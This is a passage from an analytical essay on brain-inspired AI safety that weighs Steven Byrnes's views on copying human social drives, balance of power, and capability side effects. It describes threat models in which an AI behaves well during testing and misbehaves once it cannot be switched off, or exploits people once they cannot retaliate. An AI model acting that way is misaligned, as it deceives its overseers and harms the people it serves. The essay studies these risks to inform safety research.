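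Roughly equal power may matter as much as law. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by betraying its partners but loses 30 if they retaliate, which they do half the time. Betrayal is then worth −5 on average, so even an agent with no conscience will cooperate. If the agent becomes so powerful that its partners can retaliate only one time in ten, betrayal is worth +7 on average. The agent would then still betray them if its conscience made betrayal feel 4 points worse, but not if it made betrayal feel 8 points worse. A supervisor who had watched such agents only among equals would have seen them all cooperate, and could not have told which would keep cooperating after they gained power.

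Byrnes has a similar worry about his own plan to copy human social instincts. In his research review for 2025, he says his biggest concern is probably that these instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed in a human society, with some balance of power. These conditions would have to last as long as the agent ran, and he fears that developers couldn't provide them. Speed alone could be a serious problem, because an agent that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of almost three years to prepare for an emergency court order that takes a day to issue.

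Raising a child is also an imperfect model for training an AI. Baldi and Segerie note that raising a well-behaved adult takes about two decades, while producing an aligned frontier model takes about a year. Children also learn facts and norms together, whereas developers usually train a base model first and align it afterwards. Baldi and Segerie suggest looking for more organic ways to mix the two kinds of learning.

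Defenders of brain-inspired safety can answer that institutions only work on minds with suitable motives. Fines deter people because they want to keep their money, and public criticism hurts because they care what others think. No police force could watch everyone, so laws depend on most people obeying them when unobserved. On this view, copying social drives would make AI systems easier to govern, and limiting each system's power would help to keep the balance that Byrnes thinks the drives may need. But developers would then need institutions as well as good drives, and human institutions have often failed.

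### Brain-like learning without social drives

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could be far more dangerous than a language model. He expects someone eventually to reverse-engineer or reinvent the learning algorithm that he believes produces human intelligence. He thinks this would lead to artificial general intelligence, by which he means something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself, and then to superintelligence. Such a system would be a reinforcement learning agent that plans using its own model of the world, and he thinks aligning it would be more like aligning the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than aligning today's language models.

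The danger comes from copying the learning subsystem without the social drives that the steering subsystem supplies. In an interview with Shapira, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Byrnes says that human sociality and morality, including the wish to be nice to friends and to impress people, come from the brain's reward function. If a developer replaced that function with a reward for a company's profits, the agent would still learn what people want and fear, but only because this helps it make money. It might treat customers well while they could go elsewhere and exploit them once they couldn't, which is the sort of ruthlessness Byrnes expects by default.

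Byrnes also thinks ordinary debugging will eventually fail in a catastrophically dangerous way. He expects developers to try obvious reward functions until the results are impressive. When the agent misbehaves, they will switch it off, adjust the reward and try again. This works while the agent is weak enough to control, but a more capable agent could behave well during testing and wait to misbehave until nobody could switch it off. Byrnes hopes developers who notice the problem in time will be able to find a better reward function in published research, which he is trying to supply.

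Byrnes repeats this account in his December 2026 research review, which he describes as "copied from last year, with minor updates". He says his main threat model has been the same since 2019. That threat model depends partly on a guess that training methods like those used for language models will plateau before they produce general intelligence. In the 2025 review, he admitted that they hadn't plateaued yet.

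*My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that dangerous AI is more likely to come from language models with added systems for continuous learning and executive function (the ability to direct one's own thinking). It accepts that Byrnes's kind of AI might overtake them. If the post is right, Byrnes has the wrong starting point, but his worry about drives would remain, because adding these two functions of the human brain to a model wouldn't by itself make it care about anyone.

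Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. One of his two plans would give an AI desirable goals and hope that it keeps them as it learns. The other would give it something like human social instincts, on the grounds that at least a few humans turn out wise and kind. He now sees the plans as points on a spectrum, and writes, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks". He has proposed a brain circuit behind both compassion and spite, but at the end of 2025 he still didn't know what would happen if an AI had something like human social instincts. He found the neuroscience much easier than applying it, partly because researchers have already done many experiments on brains, while brain-like general intelligence doesn't exist yet.

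Others hope that minds like ours would be easier to oversee. Parents often notice when a child is hiding something, and managers can recognise ambition or boredom without a theory of the brain. Minai's bounded alignment depends on this kind of mutual understanding. Byrnes also sees some value in familiarity, since he is unnerved that his first plan would create a motivation system unlike any that has existed.

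But partial familiarity could mislead people. Supervisors of a profit-seeking agent that talked and planned like a person might expect it to feel ashamed when they caught it lying, but it would not. People with ordinary human drives also deceive one another successfully. Baldi and Segerie think AI may be easier to interpret than human intelligence, because researchers can run much more controlled experiments on artificial networks than on brains. Making AI more familiar would help oversight less if it also made these experiments harder.

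### Capability as a side effect

Copying the brain successfully could increase risk by making AI more capable. Many leading NeuroAI researchers want greater capability. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues call for investment in fundamental NeuroAI research "to accelerate progress in AI". Their co-authors include Sussillo and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

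The projects Quanta describes have similar aims. Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University found that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. The team has also theorised that signals modelled on neuromodulators would help networks learn continuously. Mattia Gazzola's team at the University of Illinois attaches living neurons to artificial components, partly in the hope of gaining the creativity and curiosity of biological intelligence. Continuous learning would make an AI assistant more useful, but it could also change its values after its developers had tested them.

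Greater efficiency could have a similar drawback. Large AI systems need so much electricity that their owners can't easily hide them, and a government could limit them by limiting their power supply. A system as efficient as the brain could run on a laptop. Ramaswamy says a neural network could never operate on 20 watts, but researchers in brain-inspired computing are trying to get closer to that figure. If they succeed, they will weaken one of the few physical limits on AI.

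The 2024 roadmap favors proposals that would improve safety without greatly raising capability. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the result depends on how people use the improved system. Suppose a household robot does a million jobs a year and has one serious accident in every 10,000, for a total of 100 accidents. Better vision halves the accident rate, but it also makes the robot so popular that it does five million jobs a year and causes 250 accidents. People or worse robots would otherwise have done some of those jobs, so a fair assessment would have to count the accidents they would have caused.

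Defenders of NeuroAI can point out that transformers became powerful with little help from neuroscience. According to Quanta, most computer scientists aren't thinking primarily about the brain, so a few more brain-inspired ideas may not speed up their work much. But this argument also makes neuroscience seem less useful for safety. A possible answer is that companies can measure and sell capability, so they will find ways to increase it with or without neuroscience, while they have less reason to look for something like compassion. Byrnes doubts that profit-maximising companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research.

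He has concentrated on reward functions and social instincts. Discovering how the brain produces compassion, without discovering how the cortex learns, would do little to help developers make their systems more capable, whereas discovering only how the cortex learns would bring his ruthless agent closer. But neuroscientists may find it hard to study one without the other, because innate drives shape human behaviour largely by training the cortex.
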